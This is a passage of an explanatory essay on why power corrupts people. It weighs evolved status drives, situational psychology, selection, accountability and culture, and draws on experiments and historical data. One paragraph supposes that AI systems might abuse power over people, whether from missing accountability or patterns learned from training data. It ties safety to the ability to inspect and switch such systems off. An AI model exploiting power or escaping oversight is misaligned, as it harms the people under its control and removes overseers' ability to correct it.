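# Why power corrupts people: evolved status drives, the situation, and what follows for AI

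## What it means to say that power corrupts, and the rival explanations

To say that power corrupts is to say that people who gain control over others tend to start using that control for themselves. Plato wanted to keep anyone out of office who would be tempted to use it for self-serving ends, according to Sturm and Antonakis's (2015) research review, *Interpersonal Power*. The familiar wording comes from a letter that the English historian Lord Acton wrote to a fellow historian, Mandell Creighton, on 5 April 1887: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*).

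Acton was arguing with Creighton over whether historians should judge popes and kings more gently than other people, not offering a theory. He had written a critical review of Creighton's history of the papacy for a journal that Creighton edited, and Creighton printed it but objected in private, as First Things recounts in *Power and corruption*. Acton thought that any presumption should be against the powerful, and should grow with their power.

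In the letter, Acton describes a pattern without stating its cause, though he hints at several. He writes that great men are nearly always bad, even when they have only influence, and worse once authority corrupts them. The first claim is about the sort of person who becomes great, and the second is about what office then does to him. Acton also writes that history's judgment must make up for the lack of legal responsibility, so perhaps the trouble is that no court could touch these people. He doesn't choose among these explanations, and psychologists, economists and political scientists have been trying to since.

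### Power, status, dominance and prestige

Power is the ability to control outcomes that matter to other people, by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. A shift manager who decides who works on Christmas Day has power. The psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) use a very similar definition in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. Sturm and Antonakis think such definitions are too narrow, because a charismatic speaker can influence people without controlling anything they need. They prefer "the discretion and the means to asymmetrically enforce one's will over others". They have a point about charisma, but the narrower definition is easier to test, because an experimenter can give a stranger control over someone else's money but can't make them charismatic.

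Status is the respect and esteem that others grant a person. In *The Perils of Power*, the host of the radio programme Hidden Brain said he listens to Doctors Without Borders because he respects it, even though it can neither fire him nor cut his pay. A permit clerk whom nobody admires has power without status, because the clerk can delay an application for a month. Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a digest of the 2003 paper of the same name, stresses that power and status can each exist without the other.

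People also gain rank in different ways. Dominance is rank won or held by force, threat or intimidation, as when a child always gets the swing because the others are afraid of him. Prestige is rank that others freely grant for skill or knowledge, as when everyone in a climbing club asks the best climber about the route. One person can have both. Junior surgeons, for example, may follow a senior colleague for her skill and keep quiet around her because of her temper.

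These distinctions affect what a study can find. Sturm and Antonakis cite work by Blader and Chen in which status was associated with treating others more justly, and power with treating them less justly. A study that combined the two as "high rank" could average out the opposite effects and find none.

Power corrupts people when they use it to benefit themselves at the expense of those they have power over, against rules they accept or profess, and exploit others more than they would have without it. For example, the treasurer of a residents' association might vote for a rule against private spending, then charge his own plumbing to the common fund. If he had been stealing just as much from his previous employer, the new post hasn't corrupted him. Calling someone corrupted by power is therefore a claim about what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly.

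### Why a trait spread, and what happens in the person

There are two correct explanations for why people like sugar. The evolutionary cause is that sweet foods carried energy, so ancestors who sought them out left more descendants and the liking spread. The present cause is that someone eating cake finds the taste pleasant and takes another bite. She isn't trying to leave descendants and may not want any.

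Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it spread because it helped its bearers reproduce. People can act on an adaptation without aiming for the result it evolved to produce, and even while deliberately preventing that result, as when couples who use contraception still want sex.

Suppose that, over many generations, leaders who took extra food and mates left more children. Selection could then have favoured people who enjoy being in charge and who, once in charge, come to feel that a larger share is fair. A new leader with those feelings could become corrupt without having planned to, and he may have been sincere when he promised to be different. Asking him about his motives would therefore tell us little about whether the evolutionary account is right.

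Knowing what causes a behavior now doesn't tell us how that cause arose. Suppose an experiment shows that people with power pay less attention to those below them. People might have evolved a special response to rank, or they might simply learn to pay less attention to anyone who can't hurt them. A status drive is a motive, shaped by natural selection, that makes rank over others rewarding in itself. Showing that people have one therefore requires evidence both that rank is rewarding in itself now and that selection for rank is the reason.

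### Does power change people, or attract a certain kind?

If a survey found that managers lie more than their staff do, managing people might have made them liars, or liars might be more likely to apply for management jobs or to interview well. Sturm and Antonakis raise this objection to much of the field research. People who are easily corrupted may seek power, so a correlation between power and bad behaviour doesn't establish what power does to people.

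Selection can also happen through voters, who may put selfish people in charge even if those people want power no more than others do. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports a laboratory game in which players elected representatives to contribute to a common goal on their behalf. After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed significantly less than those who were voted out. The comparison rests on just 15 paired observations, and after the second game the difference was only a tendency.

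The cleanest way to tell whether power makes people selfish or selfish people seek power is to assign power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with business students in Switzerland in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their first experiment, they picked 162 leaders at random and let each decide how to split real money with followers sitting anonymously in the same room. Leaders had either one or three followers and either three or four options. The selfish options paid the leader more, but followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39% with one follower and three options, and 78% with three followers and four options. Since roles were assigned at random, the gap can't come from selfish people seeking the more powerful role.

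A second experiment compared leaders' choices with their own stated standards. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the participants what a responsible leader should choose, and almost nobody named the selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed that option, 47% of those with low power never took it, compared with 19% of those who received more power.

The experiments don't quite show that power changed these people's characters. The fourth option offered three times the gain of the ordinary selfish one, so leaders who had it also faced a larger temptation. In the second experiment, the extra followers split the same loss three ways, losing 20 points each where a single follower lost 60, which may have made the choice feel less cruel. A leader with the same scruples as before could have behaved worse simply because the deal was better. Random assignment rules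 out selection, but it doesn't show whether power changed the leaders themselves or only their opportunities.

Very close elections assign office almost at random. The winner and the runner-up should be alike on average, so the runner-up's later life indicates what the winner's would have been without office. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. *The Private Gains from Political Office* (Bastos, 2025) applied it to the declared wealth of Brazilian mayoral candidates, using data from over 10,000 elections. Across the full sample, winners and runners-up both grew richer by about 11 to 12% a year, with no reliable gap between them. Where local institutions were weak, though, mayors gained an extra 7.5 to 10.5 percentage points a year. *On the Returns to Holding Political Office* (Berg, 2020) used a similar comparison for Swedish local politicians and found no monetary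 gain from office, early or late.

The method has limits. Growing wealth isn't proof of theft, and because everyone in the comparison ran for office, it can't show whether candidates are greedier than people who never run. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers can also produce flukes. One study that did this claimed that winning a race for US governor adds 5 to 10 years of life, a finding that drew heavy criticism. When *Bayesian model averaging for nonparametric discontinuity design* reanalyzed the data, the standard method gave an effect of 9.4 years, but a more flexible analysis found that a flat line with a lot of noise explained the data about as well.

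### Why "how much is the drive?" may have no answer

The abuse may not divide into shares from each candidate cause, such as 70% from drive and 30% from the situation. In that case, even someone who knew every relevant fact could not give the percentages.

In an invented example, four towns have 100 officials each. The officials have a status drive in only two of the towns. One town of each kind has accountability, meaning that its officials must answer for their conduct to someone who can penalize them. The table shows how many officials in each town abuse their position.

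| | No accountability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Status drive present | 50 | 10 |
| Status drive absent | 10 | 10 |

The town with 50 abusers has 40 more than the others, and how we divide those 40 between the drive and the lack of accountability depends on which we remove first. If we remove the drive first, abuse falls from 50 to 10 and introducing accountability afterwards changes nothing, so the drive explains all 40. If we introduce accountability first, abuse also falls from 50 to 10 and removing the drive afterwards changes nothing, so the lack of accountability explains all 40.

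Averaging the two orders would credit each factor with 20. This method, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is a good convention for splitting a bill. But it gives 20 and 20 for any table of this shape, whatever the drive is and however the oversight works, so it adds no information about the causes beyond what the table already shows.

Percentages do make sense when effects add up. If the cells held 50, 30, 30 and 10, each factor would account for 20, whichever was changed first. The estimates from the first Swiss experiment look nearly additive. Adding followers raised the chance of a selfish choice from 39 to 61% for leaders with three options, and from 59 to 78% for leaders with four. But Bendahan and colleagues took those estimates from a model that left out any interaction between the two factors, which is partly why the effects look additive. When they included an interaction,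 it was marginally significant.

The Brazilian figures look more like the invented towns. Winning office raised wealth where oversight was weak and did little or nothing where oversight was strong. Because the enrichment required both office and weak oversight, it can't be divided into separate shares for each. A researcher can ask how abuse would change if one factor changed and everything else stayed the same, but the answer will depend on those other conditions.

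### The five explanations

Those who have tried to supply the cause that Acton left out have mostly given one of these answers.

- Natural selection gave people a status drive, and those who reach the top exploit their position because doing so once left more descendants.
- Holding power changes how anyone thinks, by drawing attention to rewards and loosening restraint.
- Power frees people to act on the character they already had, and the wrong characters are the keenest to get it.
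- Power without accountability is enough, because ordinary self-interest does the rest when nobody can impose a sanction.
- Cultures teach people what power is for, and some teach that it is for the benefit of whoever holds it.

These explanations overlap more than their supporters sometimes admit. An evolved drive could explain why power changes thinking. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, who hold that power changes thinking, also say that accountability limits the change, according to Psych Safety. But the explanations differ on what an intervention would do. If the wrong people seek power, filling offices by lottery should help a great deal; if a lack of accountability is enough to corrupt people, those chosen by lottery would abuse power too. If people learn from their culture to abuse power, the same office with the same oversight should produce abuse in some societies and not in others.

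Which explanation is right matters for artificial intelligence because developers are starting to let AI systems act and control things that people need. If an evolved drive is necessary for the human pattern, then a system without one might escape it, as some people argue. If missing accountability is sufficient to corrupt any agent with goals of its own, then a system without the drive is still a risk, and safety depends on whether someone can inspect the system and switch it off. If the pattern is cultural, language models might learn it from their training data, which includes a great deal of human writing about what people do with power. And if character determines how power is used, the outcome depends mostly on the dispositions training gives a system and on which systems developers put in charge.

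## The view that evolution made people exploit power

Acton thought that authority made great men worse, which is puzzling if some of them meant well on the way up. The evolutionary explanation treats the good intentions and the later abuse as two halves of one inherited pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out the argument in 2008. It runs roughly like this:

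1. A man who uses high rank to take several wives, and to give his own children more of the meat, leaves more descendants than a man of the same rank who doesn't.
2. He won't get the rank by announcing that plan, because nobody would choose a chief on those terms.
3. He could lie about it, but people are imperfect liars and others often catch them.
4. Someone who honestly believes that the present leaders are rotten, and that he would do better, has no lie to hide.
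5. Selection therefore favours people who sincerely want to help the tribe while they are out of power and who, once in power, find that it feels good and that they deserve its rewards.

The reformer doesn't consciously plan any of this, just as someone eating cake isn't planning to have descendants. Yudkowsky guesses that most of the original Communist revolutionaries sincerely wanted to help the workers. If he is right, the good intentions of people who overthrow a corrupt regime are weak evidence that they will rule better, since the old rulers may have started with the same intentions.

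Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the pull. After a reporter wrote a hostile article about him, he wrote his own account and realised that he could make the reporter look as bad as he liked, with nobody to stop him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure. He recognised the rush for what it was and sat still, and it faded in a few minutes. This is weak evidence, because he already believed the theory and the rush might have been the pleasure of getting even.

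Researchers can check the first step by counting children. The fourth and fifth are much harder to check, and they leave out the followers. If a sincere reformer becomes another greedy chief, the people who backed him lose meat, and perhaps a chance to marry. Selection should then also favour followers who ignore how sincere a man sounds and judge him by how he shares meat. Sincerity would keep helping men gain power only if followers stayed fairly easy to fool, and there is no reason in the argument to expect that they did.

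### Did high rank bring more children?

In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist Laura Betzig studied records of how people settled conflicts in over a hundred societies. Conflicts are a sensible place to look for power, because a man who can wrong his neighbours and still get the verdict has power over them. Betzig found that despotism and unequal reproduction went closely together in traditional societies. Men with despotic power used it to have more children and to help their relatives have more.

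That supports the first step at the top of the scale, where rulers could take what they wanted. But societies with despots also tend to differ from others in size, wealth and military organisation, so comparing societies can't show that the despot's power alone made the difference. Nor can it show how often human ancestors lived under such rulers. If most never did, selection had few chances to favour a taste for despotism.

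*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies to test whether more ordinary differences in status are associated with reproductive success. Men counted as high in status if they were strong, good hunters, wealthy or politically influential. The measures of reproductive success were surviving children, births, child deaths, success in finding mates, and the age, health or productivity of a man's wife. The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31.

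A correlation of 0.19 is small. Status accounts for less than 4% of the variation between men in number of children (0.19 squared is 0.036). If status and number of children both follow bell curves, a man in the upper half of his society in status has about a 56% chance of also being in the upper half for number of children, compared with 50% by chance.

Small advantages can add up over many generations, though. The breeder's equation, a standard tool in genetics, gives the change in a trait per generation as its heritability times the gap between the average parent and the average person. Here is a rough calculation for the desire for status:

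- Suppose the desire correlates at 0.3 with the status a man actually reaches, and affects his number of children only through that status. It then correlates with his number of children at 0.3 × 0.19, or about 0.057.
- Suppose the standard deviation in number of children is 60% of the average. Fathers, counted once for each child, then exceed the average man's desire by 0.057 × 0.6, or about 0.034 standard deviations.
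- If selection acts only on fathers, halve that to 0.017. With a heritability of 0.3, the average desire rises by about 0.005 standard deviations per generation.

At that rate the average would rise by a full standard deviation in about 200 generations, or 6,000 years. The 0.19 comes from data, but the other inputs are guesses, and any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Still, the weakness of the correlation isn't a good reason to reject the evolutionary account.

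The measures of status are a bigger problem. A man admired for his hunting isn't exploiting anybody, and his success with women may be a reward for feeding people. Political influence, the measure closest to power, had about the same effect as hunting skill. The first step of the argument requires that greedy leaders had more offspring than fair leaders of equal rank, and von Rueden and Jaeggi's data don't compare the two.

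Using force doesn't reliably lead to more children either. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors, who lived in much the same way, did not. Some of the evidence does fit the story of the chief and his wives. Across the 33 societies, status was tied more closely to mating and births than to keeping children alive, as we would expect if men mostly used their rank to find mates. The effect of status on the number of surviving children was also about a third smaller in monogamous societies than in polygynous ones, where a man may have several wives.

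### The lineage linked to Genghis Khan

The most famous evidence that power brings descendants comes from the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons almost unchanged. *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols* (Zerjal, Xue and colleagues, 2003) compared the Y chromosomes of 2,123 men from across Asia. Most men had a pattern of their own, but one cluster of nearly identical patterns appeared in 16 populations between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. About 8% of men in the region carried it. If the sample was representative, that was about 16 million men, or 0.5% of men worldwide.

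The cluster contained little variation, so it had to be young. The researchers estimated that its common ancestor lived about 1,000 years ago, probably in Mongolia. To become so common, the lineage had to grow by about 36% per generation for 34 generations, and they calculated that chance could not plausibly explain this. They suggested that Genghis Khan and his male relatives had spread it by fathering many children, killing rival men and leaving their sons in charge of large parts of Asia. They had no DNA from Genghis Khan, so they relied on the Hazaras of Pakistan, many of whom claim descent from him and carry the cluster.

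Later work has weakened that link. John Hawks, an anthropologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reviews it in *Genomes from tombs of the Golden Horde*. In 2018, Lan-Hai Wei and colleagues studied Y chromosomes from more than 18,000 men and concluded that the lineage began closer to 2,500 years ago, long before Genghis Khan. They argue that ordinary Mongols already shared the lineage and spread it as the empire grew. Zerjal and colleagues had considered that possibility in 2003 but thought it was hard to reconcile with how varied Mongolian Y chromosomes are today.

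Other findings don't fit an origin in the ruling family very well. The lineage is most common among the Kerey tribe of Kazakhstan, where 76.5% of men carry it, and *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes*, a 2013 review, considers it unlikely that they got it from Genghis Khan. McGill University describes graves in eastern Mongolia whose contents suggested they belonged to the imperial family. The men buried there did not carry the lineage, and neither does a Chinese clan that claims descent from one of Genghis Khan's sons.

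In 2026, a team that included Hawks published DNA from tombs in Kazakhstan associated with the Golden Horde, the part of the empire that Genghis Khan's eldest son founded. All three men the team tested carried the lineage, which revived the link to the Mongol elite. But their branch of it is much less common today than the main one, according to UW–Madison's *DNA analysis provides insight into Mongol Empire's genetics*. If Genghis Khan belonged to that branch, he has far fewer than 16 million male-line descendants.

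Even if correct, the original interpretation would support the evolutionary argument less than people tend to assume. Zerjal and colleagues proposed that the lineage spread because fathers passed their social position to their sons. A timid grandson who inherited a province could have had as many wives as a ruthless one. The Y chromosome also carries few genes, and the lineage would have spread just as well if none of them affected ambition.

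### How unequal human reproduction is

If exploiting rank had helped men reproduce as much as it helps male elephant seals, a few men would have fathered most of the children. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) tested this with records of 80,223 people from 90 societies and comparable data on 49 other mammal species. It measured how unequally reproduction was distributed within each sex, after allowing for chance and age differences. Reproduction was less unequal among men than among males of most other mammals, and the gap in inequality between the sexes was also smaller. Humans were still within the normal mammalian range.

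Customs alone don't account for this, since more than 80% of human societies allow a man to have several wives. Most men in those societies have only one. Among hunter-gatherers, about 14% of married men have more than one.

Ross and colleagues think that a large part of the reason is what human fathers provide. A male who contributes only genes can give them in full to every child, but a father who provides a field has to divide it. In a simplified version of their model, a man with resources *R* and *n* wives has a number of surviving children proportional to

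*n* × (*R*/*n*)^μ

where μ measures how much children's survival depends on those resources. If μ is 0, a second wife doubles his surviving children. If μ is 0.4, she raises the number by about 52%. At 0.9 the gain is only 7%, and at 1 it disappears. The model predicts that taking many wives pays best where some men are much richer than others but children can do without much of a father's wealth, as in some herding societies.

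The data partly fit this. As the researchers predicted, reproduction was shared much more equally among men in societies that allow several wives than among males of other polygynous mammals. They also expected rules that enforce monogamy to make men's reproduction more equal, but found no clear difference between societies with and without such rules.

This doesn't refute the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, because a measure of inequality doesn't show which men had the extra children. But it suggests that men could gain fewer extra children than males of many other species. Von Rueden and Jaeggi's comparison with other primates suggests the same. In those species, the link between a male's rank and his mating success was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.66. The human figure for mating success alone was about 0.20 in polygynous societies. People may well have a status drive, but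 an argument that treats human rulers as dominant apes overstates the link between men's status and their mating success.

### Foragers who keep would-be leaders down

For most of human history, people lived in small foraging groups, and many of the groups anthropologists have observed don't tolerate chiefs. The adults, or at least the men, decide things together. Leaders come forward for particular tasks and get little or nothing extra for it. If one man starts giving orders, the others can band together against him or move to another camp. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this reverse dominance, because the ordinary members dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

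Foraging bands tend to be egalitarian, which fits poorly with the example of the chief with his wives and meat. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he thought of the argument before he learned this, and says that someone would need to restate it in terms of the power that existed in those bands.

Von Rueden and Jaeggi tested the objection that rank hardly mattered among foragers. If that were true, status should have had less effect on reproduction among foragers than among farmers and herders. The correlation between status and reproduction was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools, 0.18 for farmers with ploughs and 0.29 for herders, and the differences were not statistically significant. The figure for herders is based on only 15 results. Status therefore seems to give foragers about the same small reproductive benefit as it gives most other people.

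Leaders in these bands rarely take a bigger share than anyone else, which limits what we can conclude from the 0.18. Foragers who gain from status seem to do so mostly by being good hunters and useful allies, and their neighbours freely give them respect and sometimes mates. This is evidence that people desire admiration, which could make them generous, but it is not much evidence about whether they are ready to exploit others.

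A better reply from defenders of the evolutionary account is that people don't need to gang up on bullies unless some of them try to bully. The constant work of stopping men from dominating others therefore suggests that the urge to dominate exists. Selection might have favoured a conditional urge to take whatever a man's neighbours let him get away with. In a band, that would be very little. If the same man had an army and a treasury, an urge that evolved where unchecked power was scarce could do enormous damage. But ordinary greed and caution together would produce the same behaviour.

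Another reply is that anthropologists have overstated how equal foragers were. Von Rueden and Jaeggi point to groups on the west coast of North America that lived in settled villages, recognised chiefs and had more polygyny. In western North America, polygyny was more common where people had private control of places such as good fishing sites. In some Australian groups, old men held authority and many of them had several wives. Foragers today may also be more equal than those of the past because farmers have pushed them onto poor land, although anthropologists dispute this.

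How equal a band looks also depends on what counts as wealth. Smith, Smith and Codding (2023) include social networks, knowledge and skill alongside food and territory, so people who own almost nothing can still be unequal. Smith and colleagues also treat power as a consequence of wealth. On their view, a rich fishing site may explain a chief's power better than his temperament does. If the ancestral past contained both equal bands and villages with chiefs, selection on the urge to dominate probably varied from place to place, and nobody knows how strong it was on average.

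### Would a general wish for control be enough?

Even if high-ranking men did leave more children throughout human history, it wouldn't follow that people have a drive for rank. Strong, healthy and clever men may both rise in status and raise more children without any special motive. Having many children could also raise a man's status, since grown sons can support him in disputes. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found correlations that can't distinguish between these explanations, and they claim only that their result is consistent with an evolved basis for seeking status.

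The psychologist David Geary, quoted in *Motivation to Control* (2025), thinks people evolved a motive broader than a status drive, which is to control whatever affects their survival and reproduction, including food, land and other people. Laws, gossip and guilt restrain most people, and most do well enough by cooperating that despotism isn't worth the risk. Despots show how people act on this motive when those restraints are gone.

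Someone with Geary's motive would want power because it is useful. He would take over the village well to be sure of water, and he might be content to own it without anyone having to obey him. Someone with a status drive would want the other villagers to have to ask him for water. The two motives are hard to tell apart in ordinary life, because controlling people is usually a good way to get things. Separating them requires a situation in which rank brings nothing else, and experiments on the wish for power try to create one.

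Geary partly concedes a weakness in his use of despots when he says that they probably also differ from other people in how much empathy they have and how strongly they need to dominate. If so, an ordinary person freed from restraints might behave much more mildly than Nero.

People might not need to inherit the motive in any specific form. A child learns early that some actions make adults do things, and tries them again. A clerk who discovers that he can make people wait may do it because he is bored and it gets a reaction. A general ability to learn what works and a liking for having an effect could together produce a lot of petty tyranny. The evolutionary account would have more support if people enjoyed rank before they had any chance to learn its uses, or kept making sacrifices for it when it was useless to them, but counts of descendants can't provide evidence of either.

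### Queens and war

Yudkowsky's argument applies to men in particular, because a man can have many more children than a woman can. A popular extension of it is that male ambition makes rulers aggressive and that women would govern more peacefully. People often cite testosterone as the mechanism. European monarchy offers an unusual test, because some women inherited thrones that usually went to men.

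Simply comparing queens with kings could mislead, because a kingdom might accept a queen only when it was already in trouble, or only when it seemed safe. Dube and Harish (2020), in *Queens*, addressed this problem by using two accidents of birth between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. One was the sex of a monarch's first child, which is close to random, and a first-born girl makes it more likely that a woman will inherit. The other was whether earlier monarchs had a sister. Economists call such accidents instruments, and they work somewhat like random assignment as long as they affect war only by changing who rules.

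Dube and Harish found that states under queens were at war more often than states under kings. Part of the reason may be that other rulers saw queens as easy targets, since unmarried queens were more likely to be attacked than unmarried kings. But married queens were more likely to attack than married kings. Dube and Harish suggest that married queens more often enlisted their husbands to help them rule, which would have made them better able to fight.

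The result counts against the idea that male drive makes rulers aggressive. The drive of male ministers and generals doesn't explain why queens fought more than kings, because kings had male ministers and generals too. The drive of queens' husbands could have made the difference, but Dube and Harish's explanation is that husbands gave queens extra capacity to govern, which any ruler could use whatever her motives.

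This evidence is much weaker against an evolved status drive in general. War isn't corruption, and a monarch may invade a neighbour for reasons that most of her subjects share. Women may also have evolved a status drive. Ross and colleagues found that reproduction was about as unequal among women as among other female mammals, and they argue that unequally shared resources strongly affect how many children a woman raises. Rank that brought such resources could have benefited women as well as men. But a defender who argues that women evolved the drive too gives up the prediction that kings should be worse than queens, which is one of the few ways to test the account on real rulers.

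## The view that holding power changes how anyone thinks

Power could turn a sincere reformer into a greedy ruler even if evolution never prepared anyone for the change. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in 2003 that power changes people because it puts more rewards within their reach and leaves fewer people who can tell them to stop. This approach-inhibition theory soon became dominant in research on power, as Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues recount in *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2025).

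### From reward and threat to rudeness

The theory builds on the work of the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who argued that rewards and threats activate different systems in the brain. The approach system responds to signs of a reward with interest, energy and movement towards it, as when a dog hears someone open a tin of food and gets up. The inhibition system responds to signs of a threat by interrupting whatever the animal is doing and making it watchful and uneasy, as when the dog is about to take a sandwich and its owner walks in.

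*Avoidant authority* explains that in later versions of Gray's theory, a separate system handles avoiding danger, and the inhibition system settles conflicts between wanting and fearing. The revised theory still suits the study of power, since an employee who wants to interrupt her boss is also afraid to.

Suppose an actor takes over the small theatre company she has belonged to for years and now decides who gets which part. People laugh at her jokes and bring her coffee, and nobody tells her when she has talked for too long. Because she has much to gain and little to fear, her approach system becomes more active and her inhibition system less active, so she notices opportunities more than warnings. She casts the next play on first impressions and starts to see her old friends in terms of their usefulness, as a good Macbeth or a reliable worker. By spring she is interrupting everyone and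 has taken the only warm dressing room for herself.

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson break the theory down into twelve propositions. Ten of them form five pairs:

| | People with more power | People with less power |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Feel and show more positive emotion | Feel and show more negative emotion |
| Attention | Notice rewards | Notice threats and punishments |
| View of people | See others as means to their own ends | See themselves as means to others' ends |
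| Judgement | Judge others quickly and automatically | Judge others slowly and deliberately |
| Action | Go after what they want | Hold back |

The remaining two propositions are that powerful people behave more consistently and are more likely to behave in socially inappropriate ways. Corruption would come mostly from that inappropriate behaviour and from the habit of treating others as means to an end.

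The change may be gradual. Brauer and Bourhis (2006), in *Social power*, describe a style of thinking that powerful people develop over time. If that's right, an experiment that makes someone a manager for an hour may measure only the start of the change. The effect should be weaker when people could easily lose their power, because that threat keeps the inhibition system active.

### Why the theory needs no drive for rank

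For the theory to work, the theatre director only has to want things, hold back when she expects trouble, and get a job that offers more of what she wants with less trouble. She doesn't have to enjoy being above her friends. The approach system surely evolved, but it isn't a special adaptation for ruling, since dogs use it to find food.

By the same reasoning, a novelist who inherits a fortune and no longer has to please her editor should also become bolder, although she controls nobody. If experiments showed that control over people had this effect but money and freedom did not, the theory would be missing something, possibly a drive for rank.

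Keltner doesn't reject evolutionary explanations. In *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) start from the fact, which Boehm also stressed, that weaker members of a group can band together. They argue that groups therefore tend to give power to people who take an interest in others and serve the group, and then use gossip and reputation to restrain them. In one study of 48 members of a student fraternity, peers saw the more playful and engaging teasers as more powerful, whether those teasers were newcomers or established members.

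Together, the 2003 and 2008 papers suggest why well-meaning people might go wrong in office. Groups choose considerate people, and holding power then makes them less considerate. On this account, the turn towards exploitation is a side effect that need not have benefited anyone's ancestors, whereas in Yudkowsky's account it spread because it benefited them. The evidence that groups choose considerate people is rather weak, though. Some of the studies had students rate one another's influence, prominence and respect, which mixes power with status.

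### Teasing strangers and supervising workers

*Power in mixed-sex stranger interactions* reports an experiment that tested the theory by having men and women tease each other. In some pairs the man had more power, in some the woman did, and in a control group they had equal power. The participants with more power acted with less restraint and were worse at judging what their partners felt. Those with less power teased more indirectly and reported more anxiety and self-consciousness.

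The differences were largest when a man had power over a woman. But when neither partner had been given power, there was only modest evidence that men acted as if they had it. This suggests that the position matters and that men don't simply bring dominance with them, though teasing is very different from corruption such as embezzlement.

A much older experiment gave people powers closer to a real manager's. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated task. Half could raise or cut pay and transfer workers, and the rest could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that Kipnis's managers who controlled pay and transfers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 16% of those attempts.

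The 100% for managers without sanctions, which people often compare with that 16%, reflects only that those managers had nothing else to use. The students' opinions of their workers afterwards are more revealing. Managers with sanctions rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence the workers, the lower they rated the workers' worth. They were also much less likely to say that the workers had worked hard because they wanted to. Only 35% wanted to meet a worker over a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the managers without sanctions.

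With 14 students in each group, those percentages mean about 5 against 11. A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. It can also be explained without reward systems. A manager who has just promised a raise can't tell whether the worker is motivated by the money or by enjoyment of doing well, and it may be reasonable to guess that it's the money. That guess could lead to contempt for the worker. Offering a raise also isn't corrupt, because raises are meant to motivate people.

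MacLellan repeated the experiment with seven students, who supervised fictional workers by email. He found that they used their powers in only 2 of 28 attempts and suggested that managers had become less willing to assert their power. But he counted only punishments as uses of power. All four students who had the authority to offer a raise did so, which seems to weaken his explanation, though a sample of seven is too small to settle the question.

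### Boldness can be generous

People can act more freely without acting badly. In one experiment that Guinote (2017) describes in *How Power Affects People*, participants with power were quicker to move an annoying fan, which harmed no one. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) point out in *From power to action* that earlier researchers had linked power to displays of anger but also to generosity among people who already cared about others' needs. They think both results make sense if power makes people readier to act, whatever the consequences for others. Many experiments of this kind only asked people to recall a time when they had power, and psychologists dispute how well those results replicate.

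A boss who feels free to act on impulse might pay for a cleaner's dental work on the spot, while a junior manager would worry about setting a precedent. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that power increased helping more than status did when the help did nothing for the helper's status. The approach-inhibition theory can explain corruption only by adding something to boldness, such as a tempting opportunity or a person already inclined to take it.

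### Two rival mechanisms

Ana Guinote, a psychologist at University College London, thinks power narrows people's attention to their most pressing goal, an idea she calls the situated focus theory. A finance minister might feel no guilt about cutting a hospital's budget in the morning, because she is thinking about the deficit, and then sit with patients in the afternoon and be warm to them. On this view, power corrupts people when their current goal is selfish. Guinote also argues that powerful people mostly pursue goals that come with their job or temperament, rather than pleasure. She says they often show more self-control than others, persisting through difficulties and finishing demanding tasks less drained. That matters for corruption because taking bribes for ten years without being caught requires patience.

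Pamela Smith and Yaacov Trope argued in 2006 for a different mechanism, which Guinote also describes. In their account, power makes people feel more distant from others, and that distance makes them think abstractly and focus on the gist. Joe Magee and Smith later developed this idea into a social distance theory of power. A hospital director might see a shortage of beds, for example, while a nurse sees a particular patient waiting in a corridor. If this is right, people in power would do harm less out of greed than because they don't picture anyone in particular, and making directors spend time on the wards might do more good than auditing their expenses.

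Some experiments fit situated focus better than the idea that power generally makes people judge quickly. When Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park assigned people to play professors or students in an email exchange about a meeting, the professors remembered more of the exchange, according to MacLellan. If power simply made people careless, the professors should have overlooked details about those below them. In one of Guinote's own experiments, powerful people ignored background information when it was irrelevant but used it as much as anyone else when it mattered.

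Kipnis's managers were reluctant to have coffee with their workers, which fits social distance. MacLellan also cites work suggesting that powerful people may be keener to approach a subordinate who is useful to them. Social distance alone wouldn't predict this, but it fits the idea that powerful people treat others as means to an end.

Guinote's case against pleasure-seeking as an explanation rests partly on research on monkeys. When the monkeys were housed alone, their dopamine systems, which are involved in motivation, looked much alike. After they moved into groups and formed a hierarchy, the dominant monkeys had higher dopamine measures, but the subordinates gave themselves more cocaine. So gaining rank seems to have changed the brain without making the animals greedier for reward. However, the subordinates may have wanted the drug more because life at the bottom of a monkey hierarchy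 is stressful.

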